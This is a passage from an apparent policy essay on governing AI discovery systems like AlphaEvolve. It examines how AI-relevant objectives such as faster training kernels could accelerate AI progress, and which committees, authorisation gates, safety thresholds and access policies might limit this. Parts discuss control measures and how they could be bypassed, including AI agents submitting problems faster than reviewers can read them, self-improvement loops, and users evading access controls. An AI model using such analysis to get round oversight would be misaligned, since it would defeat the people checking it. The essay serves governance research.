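Not everyone thinks more control is necessary. MIT Technology Review's Japanese article *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (roughly, "The day AI gives birth to a bioweapon") revisits the toxicity experiment and reports that quite a few scientists consider existing measures sufficient. Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried about fairness, because tests of legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, established institutions over newcomers and researchers in poorer countries. A rule about who may submit kernels to a discovery system would probably have the same bias.

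Others lean towards restricting the domain. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that some experts see the future in systems that are built for one research purpose, such as AlphaFold, and do not act on their own. The article also describes five cases in which Anthropic disrupted uses of its models that could have supported the development of biological weapons, including two that involved research that makes dangerous viruses more capable. Anthropic said that intent is hard to establish, particularly when sophisticated users hide their motives, and that some of the groups involved routinely evade its access controls.

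This last difficulty should be smaller for AI-relevant objectives. A biologist's request may be harmless or harmful depending on what the biologist plans to do next, so the reviewer has to guess the biologist's intentions. Speeding up the main routine in language-model training makes AI cheaper whatever the motive, so the reviewer only has to understand the objective, which the operator has already written as a program. That can still be hard when the objective is abstract and has many uses, as with bin packing, or when the evaluator runs on the customer's own machines, where the owner cannot read it.

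The biology debate offers encouraging evidence of willingness for premise 4 but little evidence of results, since most of it consists of frameworks, prototypes and plans. It also mostly concerns how the owners of AI systems check outside users. Google chose to apply AlphaEvolve to its own training kernel, and none of these schemes would have required it to ask anyone's permission.

### Rules that bind the people who ask

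In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered how an oracle could answer every question truthfully and still be dangerous, because its answers might help the people in charge of it dominate everyone else. They proposed that these people publish all questions in advance, require a supermajority, such as nine-tenths, before asking them, and commit not to ask questions that would give them great power over others.

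The rules support one another. A promise depends on the people who make it, but publication lets outsiders see whether they are keeping it. Publication has to come in advance because nobody can take back an answer. The supermajority lets a small minority block a question, such as two members on a committee of ten.

None of this was about making AI cheaper, so it would need some adaptation to apply to AI-relevant objectives. The standard of "great power over others" would have to change first. No single 1% cut in training costs gives a laboratory great power over others, so a committee that judged each kernel separately would approve all of them. A limit on the total savings each year would make more sense. The committee could estimate how much each proposed run might save, subtract that from the allowance, and refuse further AI-relevant problems when nothing was left. Its estimates would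 often be wrong, but it could correct them once the results came in.

Publishing the questions would require publishing the evaluators, since a title like "improve tiling" reveals very little about what the search will reward. Companies would strongly object, because an evaluator for a kernel or a chip contains details of the design, and competitors could use a laboratory's list of objectives to see which parts of its software it expects to speed up. A confidential panel of outsiders might be a tolerable compromise, although publication would let many more people look for problems the panel missed.

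The outcome depends on who can vote. If all ten members work for the owner and hold its shares, nine votes for cheaper training should be easy to get. The nine-tenths rule would make a difference only if at least two members were independent and willing to vote no together.

The committee could not vote on every run either. An oracle might answer a handful of momentous questions, while AlphaEvolve can move between problems with a new seed and metric. Voting on categories would be more practical. For example, problems in pure geometry might be approved automatically, while any evaluator that times code on AI chips might need a vote.

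### How much a delay would achieve

Even a committee that approved every problem would take time, and the delay itself might be useful. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tested a related idea by simulating agents that search for new capabilities. The implications for people who submit problems are therefore inferred from the paper.

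Each simulated agent faces a large pool of hypotheses, at least nine in ten of which are useless. It picks one, spends a fixed amount of time testing it, and keeps it if it helps. Some hypotheses become available only after the agent has confirmed others. An agent's intelligence is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of choosing at random, which is 0.9 for a "superintelligent" agent and 0.1 for a "regular" one. In the digital scenario, a test takes one unit of time. Luuk then adds ten gates at the points that the most later discoveries depend on. The agent must wait for authorisation at each gate, so a test there takes twenty units.

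Without gates, the superintelligent agent finishes in 10.5 units on average and the regular one in 90.3. With gates, they need 51.5 and 146. The delays slow the superintelligent agent by a factor of 4.9 and the regular agent by 1.6, so the superintelligent agent's speed advantage shrinks from a factor of 8.6 to 2.8. The superintelligent agent wastes little time on useless hypotheses, so waiting makes up most of its total. It also puts off the gated hypotheses because they take longer to test, and then has to test them all at the end.

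These figures are relative, and the absolute ones are less comforting. The gates delay the superintelligent agent by 41 units and the regular agent by almost 56, and the superintelligent agent with gates still finishes well before the regular agent without them.

The basic effect should carry over to discovery systems. If a search takes time *S* and approval takes time *A*, the work takes 1 + *A*/*S* times as long with approval as without it. A four-day review makes an eight-day search take one and a half times as long, and a one-day search five times as long. As the systems become faster, the same review slows them by a larger factor.

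However, Luuk's gates operate during the search, whereas a review of submitted problems would come before it. Once reviewers approved a problem, the system could test thousands of programs without stopping. An operator with many ideas could also submit next month's problems while this month's were running, so after an initial wait the number of finished runs would hardly fall. Delay would keep the total down only if reviewers could handle just a few problems. If they could review only ten AI-relevant problems a year, the simple model's total could not rise much above 0.5%, however many operators wanted to submit.

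Luuk also concedes that purely digital domains weaken barriers of this kind. In the physical scenario, a test takes a hundred units instead of one, and even an agent that always picks the best option needs 902 units, compared with 9.4 in the digital scenario. No company can remove that physical delay. In a digital domain, authorisation is often the only barrier, and Luuk expects commercial pressure to erode it. The search for better algorithms is about as digital as a domain can be, since its experiments are program runs.

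Luuk proposes to "put physics in the loop", for instance by requiring keys or approvals that software cannot supply for itself. For a discovery system, two people might have to unlock the AI chips before an evaluator could time anything on them. This would inconvenience kernel engineers but would not affect someone working on cap sets.

The simulation is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because its gates always open after the wait, while a real committee can refuse. It is too optimistic in leaving out competition between developers, since a laboratory that expects its rivals to skip the review has a strong reason to skip it too.

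### Side effects of harmless problems

Premise 2 is the easiest to attack. Many mathematical results have turned out to be useful for something their discoverers had not considered. Links between numerical optimisation, sphere packing and neural networks are already known, and there may be many more that nobody has noticed. A discovery system restricted to ordinary mathematical problems could therefore contribute a good deal to AI even if none of its recorded objectives looked suspicious.

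GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* raises a similar worry about biology. It argues that the debate has concentrated on deliberate misuse and should give more weight to accidents, since AI will increase both the amount of biological work and the number of people doing it. Checking people's intentions does little about harm that well-meaning people cause by mistake, and screening objectives would likewise do little about a theorem that happens to speed up training.

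The main reply is that harmless runs make AI cheaper less often. An AI-relevant run gets a higher score for each step towards cheaper AI, while a harmless run produces one only by luck. The Gemini kernel and AlphaTensor's hardware gains both came from searches that rewarded speed on AI chips. Rare side effects could still matter, but only if they were very large. With *v*₁ at 0.05%, harmless runs would match AI-relevant ones only if, say, one in 200 led to a 10% cut in the cost of AI.

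An owner can also learn from experience. If work on numerical optimisers keeps helping AI developers, the owner can start treating such problems as AI-relevant, which lowers the average side effect of the problems still classed as harmless. This doesn't undo the effect of results already published, because anyone who has read a theorem can keep using it.

The reply seems good enough for cap sets and circle packings, which are far from anything AI developers spend money on. It is much weaker for optimisation, scheduling and linear algebra, where problems may range continuously from harmless to AI-relevant. Premise 2 compares the two kinds as if there were a clear gap between them.

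### General models that can do the same work

Another objection is that controlling a specialised system achieves nothing if a general one can replace it. Chan and colleagues mention that Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, has designed new protein binders (proteins made to attach to a chosen target) that worked in laboratory experiments. DeepMind had earlier built a specialised system, AlphaProteo, for this task. Speeding up software should be easier for a general model than designing proteins, because the model can write and time the code without a laboratory. A general model already writes AlphaEvolve's edits.

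If the objection is right, *v*₁ in the simple model is too high. It should include only the savings that nobody would have found without the restricted system. Suppose engineers with a general model would have found four-fifths of them anyway. Then each AI-relevant run adds 0.01% instead of 0.05%, and fifty runs add 0.5% instead of 2.5%. The choice of problem still affects the total, but the total is much smaller.

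This is a serious objection to any policy that covers only restricted discovery systems, and it damages the case for domain restrictions just as much. The two views differ in their remedies. An owner cannot confine a general model to mathematics without giving up most of its value, but can refuse certain objectives and leave everything else alone. Anthropic already does something like this in biology, where, according to Bettelheim and Owens, its recent models restrict research queries that people could misuse. A company could in principle treat requests to optimise training kernels the same way.

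The company might not want to impose such a rule. Dangerous biology is a tiny part of what customers pay for, while making code run faster is ordinary work for many programmers, including the company's own engineers, who would be among the first to complain. Someone refused by one provider could also go to another, so the rule would have to cover every model good enough to do the work, and the number of such models keeps growing.

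General models create a difficulty for premise 3 as well, because the operator might not be a person. An AI agent with access to a discovery system could pick its own problems, write the evaluators and submit them much faster than a committee could read them. A few of Carter and Butchello's interviewees had a similar concern, and suggested that basic user checks, combined with access through an interface, could keep language models and other bots away from biological tools. The natural reply is to hold a named person or organisation responsible for everything their agents submit. The argument would still work under that rule, provided whoever was responsible knew what the agents were asking for.

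### Finding a result and applying it

The last objection is that discovery may be the wrong place to intervene. Luuk notes that a theorem gives nobody physical control until someone builds it into an engineered system. Likewise, an algorithm saves no computing time until a developer uses it. If application is the decisive step, limits on the choice of problem would obstruct a lot of interesting research to prevent something that may never happen, and would do nothing about useful results that people find by other means.

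The simple model can include this if *g* is the saving when a developer uses the result and *a* is the probability that one does, so that a run's expected value is *v* = *a*·*g*. The choice of problem affects both. If an engineer asks for a faster version of a routine that a laboratory runs every day, *a* is high because the result fits straight into existing software and the evaluator has already timed it on the right chip. A mathematician who asks for a multiplication method with fewer steps may get a result with a larger *g*, but someone still has to turn it into a program that runs well on real hardware, and perhaps nobody will.

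The objection is a good one for theorems but has little force for kernels, where finding a result and applying it are nearly the same step. An owner should therefore probably worry less about abstract problems than about ones close to a working training system. Side effects are also less of a problem in pure mathematics, because a chance discovery there usually needs much more work before it saves anyone money.

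An alternative is to control how results are applied. Once a result is public, that would mean supervising every AI developer who might read it, whereas a rule about which problems the system may work on has to bind only the system's owner and its customers. The difference is smaller inside a laboratory that keeps its results private, because its engineers have to test a new kernel before using it in an expensive training run, and the laboratory could require a second approval at that point.

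## Laboratories that use the system to cut their own computing costs

Novikov and colleagues describe four cases in which Google used AlphaEvolve on its own infrastructure. In each case, somebody checked that the new code worked and was better than the old code before Google applied it. The white paper does not mention anyone considering whether Google should be making AI cheaper.

### Four results on Google's infrastructure

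The oldest result appears to concern data-centre scheduling. A program called Borg assigns incoming jobs to Google's machines. If a machine runs out of memory, it can't accept another job even when half its processors are idle, so that processing capacity is stranded. Google wanted a rule for assigning jobs to machines that would leave less capacity stranded.

Suppose a job would take up a fraction *c* of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction *m* of its free memory. The rule that AlphaEvolve found gives that machine the priority

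−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*),

and Borg favours the machine with the highest priority. The last two terms penalise a machine on which the job would use up one resource much faster than the other.

A simulator scored the candidates on past workloads. Google tested the winning rule on recent workloads not used in the search, then deployed it across its whole fleet. Measurements confirmed that the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. A bad rule could have wasted capacity but could not have sent a job to an unsuitable machine, because Borg ranks only machines it has already found able to run the job. When Novikov and colleagues announced the result in May 2025, the rule had been in use for over a year.

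In the Gemini kernel case, the objective was the kernel's running time on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Google collected the sizes of the matrices that its engineers actually multiply, scored candidate tiling rules on half of them and kept the other half to test the winner. The winning rule changes how the kernel divides the work but not the calculation itself, so nobody had to check the answers. It beat an expert-designed rule, and Google now uses it to train Gemini.

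In the third case, AlphaEvolve worked on an attention kernel, the code for the core calculation in transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The kernel was part of a model that Google runs at scale on graphics chips. A compiler had already optimised the code, and engineers rarely edit such code by hand. The score was total running time. The evaluator compared each candidate's output with that of the original code on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. The kernel became 32% faster and the code around it 15% faster.

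If attention took a fifth of the model's running time, the faster kernel would cut the cost of running the model by about 5%. But Novikov and colleagues don't say that Google deployed the kernel, and the public announcement mentions only future savings.

The last case was an arithmetic circuit in the part of the TPU that multiplies matrices. The objectives were to reduce the circuit's area and power consumption, although the white paper does not explain how the evaluator estimated them. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits, the chip's designers verified the change, and Google included it in a forthcoming TPU. The change probably saved nothing, because software that Google uses later in the design process had independently found the same improvement.

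These cases test the domain restrictions discussed earlier. A ban on evaluators that time code on AI chips would have stopped both kernels but allowed the scheduling rule, which needed only a simulator, and probably the circuit. Scheduling is also a real example of the worry about bin packing, since Google treated it as a bin-packing problem in which every item has two sizes.

The cases are less useful for estimating *v*₁, the average saving from an AI-relevant run in the simple model above, because Google has published its successes without saying how many searches found nothing.

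### How large the kernel saving could become

The kernel's share of training time follows from the two published figures. Let *p* be that share before the change. If "23% faster" means that the kernel now takes 1/1.23 of its old time, then

*p* × (1 − 1/1.23) = 1%, so *p* ≈ 5.3%.

If it means that the kernel takes 23% less time, then *p* = 1%/0.23 ≈ 4.3%. Both calculations assume that every second saved in the kernel shortens training by a second, which would not be true if the chips did other work at the same time. The 1% is also rounded, so the true saving could be anywhere between 0.5% and 1.5%, which would put *p* between about 2.7% and 8% on the first reading.

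This share limits what further work on the same kernel could achieve. On the first reading, a kernel that took no time would save 5.3% of the original training time. To save 5%, the kernel would have to run about 15 times as fast as the original. Another improvement of 23% would save only about 0.8%, because the kernel would already take up less of the training time.

A laboratory that wants large savings therefore has to improve many kernels, and other parts of its system as well. This helps anyone trying to control the choice of problems, because a long series of AI-relevant objectives should be easier to notice than one lucky search.

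### Later uses and the model inside the system

In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues described AlphaEvolve as a core part of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing its next TPUs. AlphaEvolve proposed a counterintuitive circuit that was so efficient that Google built it into the chip. It also took two days to find better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, a small and fast store of data. That work had previously taken people months.

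Some other uses have less to do with AI. AlphaEvolve cut unnecessary storage writes in Spanner, Google's database, by 20%, and suggested compiler changes that reduced the space software takes up by nearly 9%. None of these figures measures how much cheaper AI has become, but they suggest that *N*, the number of runs in a year, has grown and that AI-relevant objectives are now a normal part of the workload.

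Google also used AlphaEvolve to develop safety measures for advanced AI models, though the 2026 account gives no details. Whoever controls the choice of problems could encourage work like this while limiting work on kernels. A domain restriction can't separate the two, because both fall in the same domain.

In the white paper, Novikov and colleagues acknowledged that using Gemini to speed up Gemini's own training is circular. They also found that the system improves as the language model inside it improves, so better models lead to better searches, which feed back into better models. They described the gains so far as moderate and said that each cycle takes months.

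The gains from a loop like this could level off. If the first round saves 1% and each later round saves half as much as the one before, all the rounds together save about 2%. If each round instead saved at least as much as the last, the gains would keep building up. Google has published nothing that shows which pattern is closer to the truth. The limit on how much any single kernel can be improved is a reason to expect shrinking returns, but a stronger model might also tackle problems that the previous one could not.

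Another loop may matter more. Novikov and colleagues called it a natural next step to distil AlphaEvolve's performance into the next generation of language models, training them to do unaided what current models can do only with AlphaEvolve's search. They do not specify which problems Google would use for this. Mathematical problems would be an obvious choice because their evaluators are fast and reliable.

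If Google trained Gemini on the records of these runs, a run on circle packing could help improve Gemini even though a tighter packing has no use in AI. This would undermine the premise that harmless objectives add little to AI progress. To keep the premise true, an owner would also need a rule about how the records of harmless runs are used.

### The owner's incentive

Google has an unusually strong reason to submit AI-relevant objectives because computing is one of its largest costs. It can also score savings automatically, since it already keeps records of past workloads and can time code on its own chips. An outside mathematician with the same search system would have neither this incentive nor these means of scoring.

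The scheduling rule gives some idea of the money involved. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported capital spending of about $91 billion for 2025, the last full year, and early in 2026 it forecast roughly twice as much for the year ahead. A rough estimate for 2025 needs three assumptions:

- About 60% of the money went on servers, which makes $55 billion.
- A year's spending on servers is close to the yearly cost of owning the fleet.
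- Recovered capacity is worth as much as the same capacity bought new.

The rule is then worth 0.7% of $55 billion, or about $380 million a year, and perhaps twice that at the 2026 rate of spending.

This estimate is probably too high. While a company is expanding its fleet, its spending exceeds the yearly cost of ownership. The rule also balances processors against memory, so it may do little for the AI chips that account for much of the spending. If ordinary servers made up only a quarter of the $55 billion, the saving would be just under $100 million. However, the estimate leaves out buildings and electricity, which would raise it.

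Even the low figure is far more than a search should cost. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from its language models, and that it is feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on each candidate. At an assumed $2 an hour, spending 100 hours on each of 5,000 candidates would cost $1 million, which the laboratory would recover within days.

Google also doesn't need permission from anyone outside the company. The laws discussed earlier don't require it, and an access policy for customers would not apply. The white paper thanks several senior people inside the company for reviewing the kernel work, including Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. People with the standing to object therefore knew about it, but they seem to have had no rule that gave them grounds to object. A company that saves money with every accepted result has little reason to write one.

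### Similar work at other companies

*KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system that Meta also has for this purpose, in which language-model agents write kernels for several makes of AI chip. Like AlphaEvolve, it searches through variants of a program, and it also looks up stored knowledge about the hardware. Its kernels gave correct results on all 480 combinations of operation and hardware that Meta tried. On production workloads they ran between 1.25 and 17 times as fast, and development took hours instead of weeks.

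The larger figure is less impressive than it looks because the saving depends on the kernel's share of the model's running time, which is also why the Gemini kernel saved only 1%. Making a kernel 17 times as fast saves 0.94% of the running time if the kernel accounts for 1% of it, whereas making a kernel 1.25 times as fast saves 2% if it accounts for 10%. The models Meta had in mind also include ones that retrieve and rank content, so speeding up their kernels may not necessarily make language models cheaper to run.

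KernelEvolve is a restricted discovery system with a much narrower domain than AlphaEvolve's. It can't pack circles or look for cap sets, but almost every objective it could accept is relevant to AI. A narrow domain therefore gives no protection by itself, and a regulator who exempted narrow systems would exempt KernelEvolve.

General models can do such work without a dedicated search system. Novikov and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which Nvidia used DeepSeek-R1, a general model, to write attention kernels. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff at first wrote all their code themselves, later pasted in short passages from chatbots, and then began using agents that edit whole files. These agents are general, so speeding up a kernel is one of many things they could do for the company. Controlling the choice of problems would be harder with such agents,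 because a request for a faster kernel might be one of many requests in a day.

### What the laboratories' safety policies cover

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntary safety policies that set thresholds at which the companies are supposed to take extra precautions. All three policies treat AI-accelerated research as a danger. Whether the policies cover kernel work depends on what their thresholds measure.

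*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the version of Anthropic's threshold in force since July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in computing or other inputs.

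A faster kernel would count towards this total whether a general model or a restricted discovery system found it. That is an advantage over the laws in Europe and California, which mostly disregard narrow systems. But one kernel would barely change the total, so the threshold gives nobody a reason to question a particular objective.

It is also unclear how to classify progress from a faster kernel, which lets the same chips do more training. If Anthropic measured computing by the number of chips, the extra progress would appear to come from AI. If it counted the operations the chips complete, the progress would appear to come from growth in computing, which the threshold excludes.

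Under the September 2025 version of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reached one level if people had used it to accelerate AI development and AI progress had become substantially faster than in the past as a result. A model reached a second level if it could fully automate the work of any Google team devoted to improving AI, at a similar cost.

AlphaEvolve clearly meets the first half of the first condition, since Novikov and colleagues said in 2025 that it was accelerating AI performance and research. A 1% cut in training time is far too small to meet the second half. It also would not meet the condition about automating a team, because it relies on people to choose its problems and write its evaluators.

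OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework set its levels mainly by what a model could do. A model reached the "high" level if its effect was like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The "critical" level required either a superhuman AI research scientist or progress fast enough to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A search system that excelled at kernels but could do nothing else would probably not reach the high level, however much money it saved.

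Laboratories revise these documents often, so DeepMind's and OpenAI's current wording may differ. But none of the three, as written, would have required anyone to approve an objective before a search began. A laboratory could submit one AI-relevant problem after another, and the policy would apply only once the total effect, or some model's ability, had become very large.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

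The best outside evidence on how large that total effect has become is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. The assessment covers general models, so it can show AI's effect on AI research as a whole but not what a system like AlphaEvolve adds.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

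The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the factor falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories.

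METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, although it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. It gave no separate figures for each stage of training, so a reader can't tell whether faster kernels played any part. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress that might have helped answer this, because it said the material could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic may simply have wanted to protect its lead, but its stated reason implies that such details would be very useful to a competitor.

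Not everyone accepts the 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45,

where *L* is research labour, whether by people or AI, and *C* is the computing available for experiments. If AI doubles *L* and nothing else changes, progress becomes about 1.46 times as fast. If the company doubles *C* as well, progress becomes twice as fast, and AI labour alone accounts for a little under half of the increase. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below 50%.

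Tadepalli concludes that regulators should consider limiting the computing used for research. Faster kernels would weaken a cap on the number of chips, because the same chips could do more research, but they would not weaken a cap on the number of operations. An algorithm that needed fewer operations, such as a better method of multiplying matrices, would weaken both caps.

The history of Anthropic's threshold shows that even good data leaves a company much room for judgement. In May, METR (2026) criticised the company's February risk report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. A restricted discovery system would contribute in this way, by doing one part of the work very well.

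In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

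Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read it as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

A threshold based on the total is a poor way to control single contributions of 1% if specialists with internal data can disagree about whether the total has doubled. But a laboratory can't avoid such a threshold by splitting the work into small pieces or giving some of them to a narrow system.

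### Whether this is only ordinary engineering

One could reply that none of this needs special rules, because engineers have always tuned kernels, packed jobs onto machines and simplified circuits. On this view, AlphaEvolve does the same work a little better, and even Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate.

Greenblatt's formula gives a rough test of this. Suppose a laboratory cuts its computing costs by 1% and spends the savings on experiments. *C* rises by about 1%, and progress becomes about 0.45% faster. Doubling the rate of progress this way would require 4.7 times as much computing for the same money, or about 150 successive savings of 1%. Google has reported two savings of roughly that size in deployment. On this measure the reply is correct, and AlphaEvolve's 2025 results fall far short of the acceleration that METR reported at Anthropic.

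AlphaEvolve's contribution is smaller still if people would have found the same improvements anyway. For example, if Google's engineers would have found an equally good tiling rule a year later, AlphaEvolve contributed one year of the 1% saving.

The formula also includes labour, where the effect could be larger. According to the white paper, AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise the kernel from several months of engineering (weeks, according to the public announcement) to days. If kernel work took up 2% of a laboratory's research labour and a discovery system did nearly all of it, the engineers could do other work, *L* would rise by about 2%, and progress would be about 1.1% faster. That is more than twice the effect of the 1% saving in computing. The 2% is invented, but the example shows why the published speed-ups may leave out much of what the owner gains.

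Faster optimisation can also increase the total amount of work. A laboratory optimises only its few most important kernels when each takes months, but if each takes days, it can also optimise dozens of smaller ones and repeat the work for every new chip.

Small contributions from ordinary work have added up to more than informed people expected before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's estimate for Anthropic was about two. Much of what AI does in a laboratory consists of ordinary tasks, such as writing code and running experiments.

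This comparison shows that many modest contributions can add up, but not that contributions from restricted discovery systems have done so. The case for worrying about AlphaEvolve's kernels today is therefore fairly weak. The case is stronger for a laboratory that runs hundreds of such searches a year, but it still lacks direct evidence. The annual allowance for AI-relevant savings suggested earlier would suit this situation better than a ban, though it would still be burdensome because it would apply to work that kernel engineers do every week.

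## Access policies: who may submit problems, and which ones

An annual allowance would bind a laboratory's own engineers, but most of the rules that owners have written so far bind customers. An access policy can restrict any of the following:

- people, for instance by admitting only vetted users or customers with a licence
- objectives, by banning some problems or allowing only approved ones
- results, by limiting what the operator may deploy, publish or sell

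In the simple model, a rule about objectives lowers *s*, the share of runs aimed at cheaper AI. A rule about results lowers *a*, the chance that a developer uses a result. A rule about people lowers the number of runs, and may raise or lower *s* depending on whom it keeps out.

The rules also differ in how hard they are to enforce. An owner can check a customer once, but has to check each new objective the customer brings. If the owner waits to check the results, everyone knows what the search found, but the customer already has the code and can ignore the rule.

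### How Google opened AlphaEvolve to customers

When Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, its own staff ran the system. Google planned to give selected academics early access.

A private preview for businesses followed on 9 December. Customers had to approach their Google Cloud representative to join the early access programme (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*). Vuskovic and Nawalgaria invited anyone with an optimisation problem that they could define in code and measure objectively. A training kernel easily meets this condition, and they listed the 1% cut in Gemini's training time among the system's proven results.

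Google Cloud's standard terms for previews, the *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (2025), also barred customers from using these products commercially or in production, or disclosing the output to third parties, without Google's written agreement. The rule was presumably meant to stop customers from relying on unfinished software. A rule like this could delay any effect on the cost of AI by keeping new algorithms in the customer's test environment. But Google could waive it at will, and Google Cloud now exempts a list of preview products from it. In May 2026, two months before AlphaEvolve's general release, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that the payments company Klarna had used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models.

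On 9 July 2026, Google made AlphaEvolve available to all Google Cloud customers (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). Few restrictions on who may use it remain. According to Google Cloud, customers that must meet FedRAMP, the US government's security standard for cloud services, or the Defense Department's equivalent have no access by default and need to request it. This restriction exists because AlphaEvolve does not support those standards, and is unrelated to what these customers might discover.

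In under fourteen months, Google went from running the system itself to selling it to almost anyone. Any limit on what customers contribute to AI progress must now come mainly from rules about objectives and results.

### What customers may not ask for

Google Cloud's *Prohibited use cases and restrictions*, dated the same day as the general release, lists two kinds of prohibited work. One is bypassing cryptographic controls, which includes reverse-engineering encryption, exploiting cryptographic protocols and getting around authentication. The other is malicious security research, such as writing scripts that exploit vulnerabilities automatically or software meant to disrupt systems without authorisation. Google says AlphaEvolve automatically restricts such work.

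The list does not include AI training. It may not be complete, because its two entries are only examples of malicious use and Google's general policy on generative AI also applies. Still, a faster training kernel would be hard to describe as malicious.

The ban on breaking cryptography removes certain objectives from a domain that otherwise stays open. A customer may look for a faster way to multiply large integers, but not for a way to break a protocol that relies on arithmetic with them. Google has already accepted that a system for finding algorithms needs some rules about objectives. A similar rule for AI would be harder to apply, because an attack usually has a recognisable target, such as a particular protocol or login system, while a routine for multiplying matrices may have hundreds of uses.

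### Customers who use AlphaEvolve on AI

Google treats AI-related uses as a selling point. Pushmeet Kohli, Google Cloud's chief scientist, includes better machine-learning models among the benefits to customers.

Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius report that, in Klarna's case, the search went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks. It doubled the throughput of one of Klarna's largest training pipelines, and model quality also improved. Klarna's engineers credited "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried".

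This is a far larger percentage than the 1% that Google saved on Gemini, but probably far less money. For example, halving a hypothetical training bill of $1 million saves $500,000, whereas cutting a hypothetical bill of $1 billion by 1% saves $10 million. Since *v*₁ in the simple model measures the cost of AI as a whole, Klarna's search adds very little to the total unless other developers learn the same tricks.

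Pebble worked on serving, which means running a trained model for users. Nvidia's AI Configurator predicts how quickly a model will respond under different hardware set-ups and recommends one. According to Pebble, the tool applied a correction factor of 0.8 to every workload, so its recommendations drifted from the best set-up. AlphaEvolve found formulas that reduced the prediction error by 56%. Better formulas could help anyone who serves models on the chips the tool covers, so this result might be used more widely than Klarna's private code.

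Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius feature sixteen organisations. Like Klarna and Pebble, Schrödinger clearly had an AI-relevant objective, because it sped up the neural networks it uses to simulate molecules. Others are harder to classify. Infineon designs chips, and Substrate simulates how to manufacture them, which may or may not help AI. Oak Ridge National Laboratory optimised kernels for scientific computing. The advertising company WPP made its models more accurate, not cheaper, although a more accurate small model can sometimes replace a large one.

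The list shows that Google welcomes some AI-relevant objectives, but three in sixteen is not an estimate of *s*, because Google chose whom to feature. Besides AlphaEvolve, Google Cloud sells neural architecture search, which generates and tests designs for a customer's neural networks, so a serious rule about AI-relevant objectives would have to cover more than one service.

### The ban on competing products

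Google restricts some AI development by its customers for commercial reasons. The December 2025 version of its service terms forbids customers from using its AI services or their output to develop "a similar or competing product or service" (Google Cloud, 2025). Google may suspend a customer immediately if it suspects a violation. Customers also may not use the output to create or improve models similar to Google's own, although they may fine-tune Google's models where a service offers that.

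These terms were still in force in mid-2026, as far as the public record shows. Google Cloud's change log, which runs to 29 July, lists new product names and a revised definition of customised models, but no change to the ban. The ban exempts customers who use Google's AI platform without any of Google's pre-trained models. This exemption probably does not cover AlphaEvolve's customers, because the system runs on Gemini.

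Suppose three companies want the same faster kernel for training a large language model. A retailer that trains a model for its own use can probably submit the problem, but a rival AI developer can't, because its model competes with Gemini. Google can, because the terms apply only to customers. A safety rule would start from how much the kernel lowers the cost of AI, and might well be strictest with Google and the rival, which spend the most on training.

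The commercial rule also forbids uses that a safety rule would allow. For example, a start-up that used AlphaEvolve to build a competing discovery service would break Google's terms even if the service only solved harmless problems such as circle packing. Google can also waive the ban for a partner that pays enough, whereas waiving a safety rule for payment would defeat its purpose.

The ban may reduce acceleration a little by accident, since it excludes some of the operators with the most to gain. However, large rivals can build their own systems, as Meta did with KernelEvolve. The ban probably mainly affects who gets the savings. An advantage of the commercial rule is that Google has a good reason to enforce it, whereas a safety rule would drive customers away.

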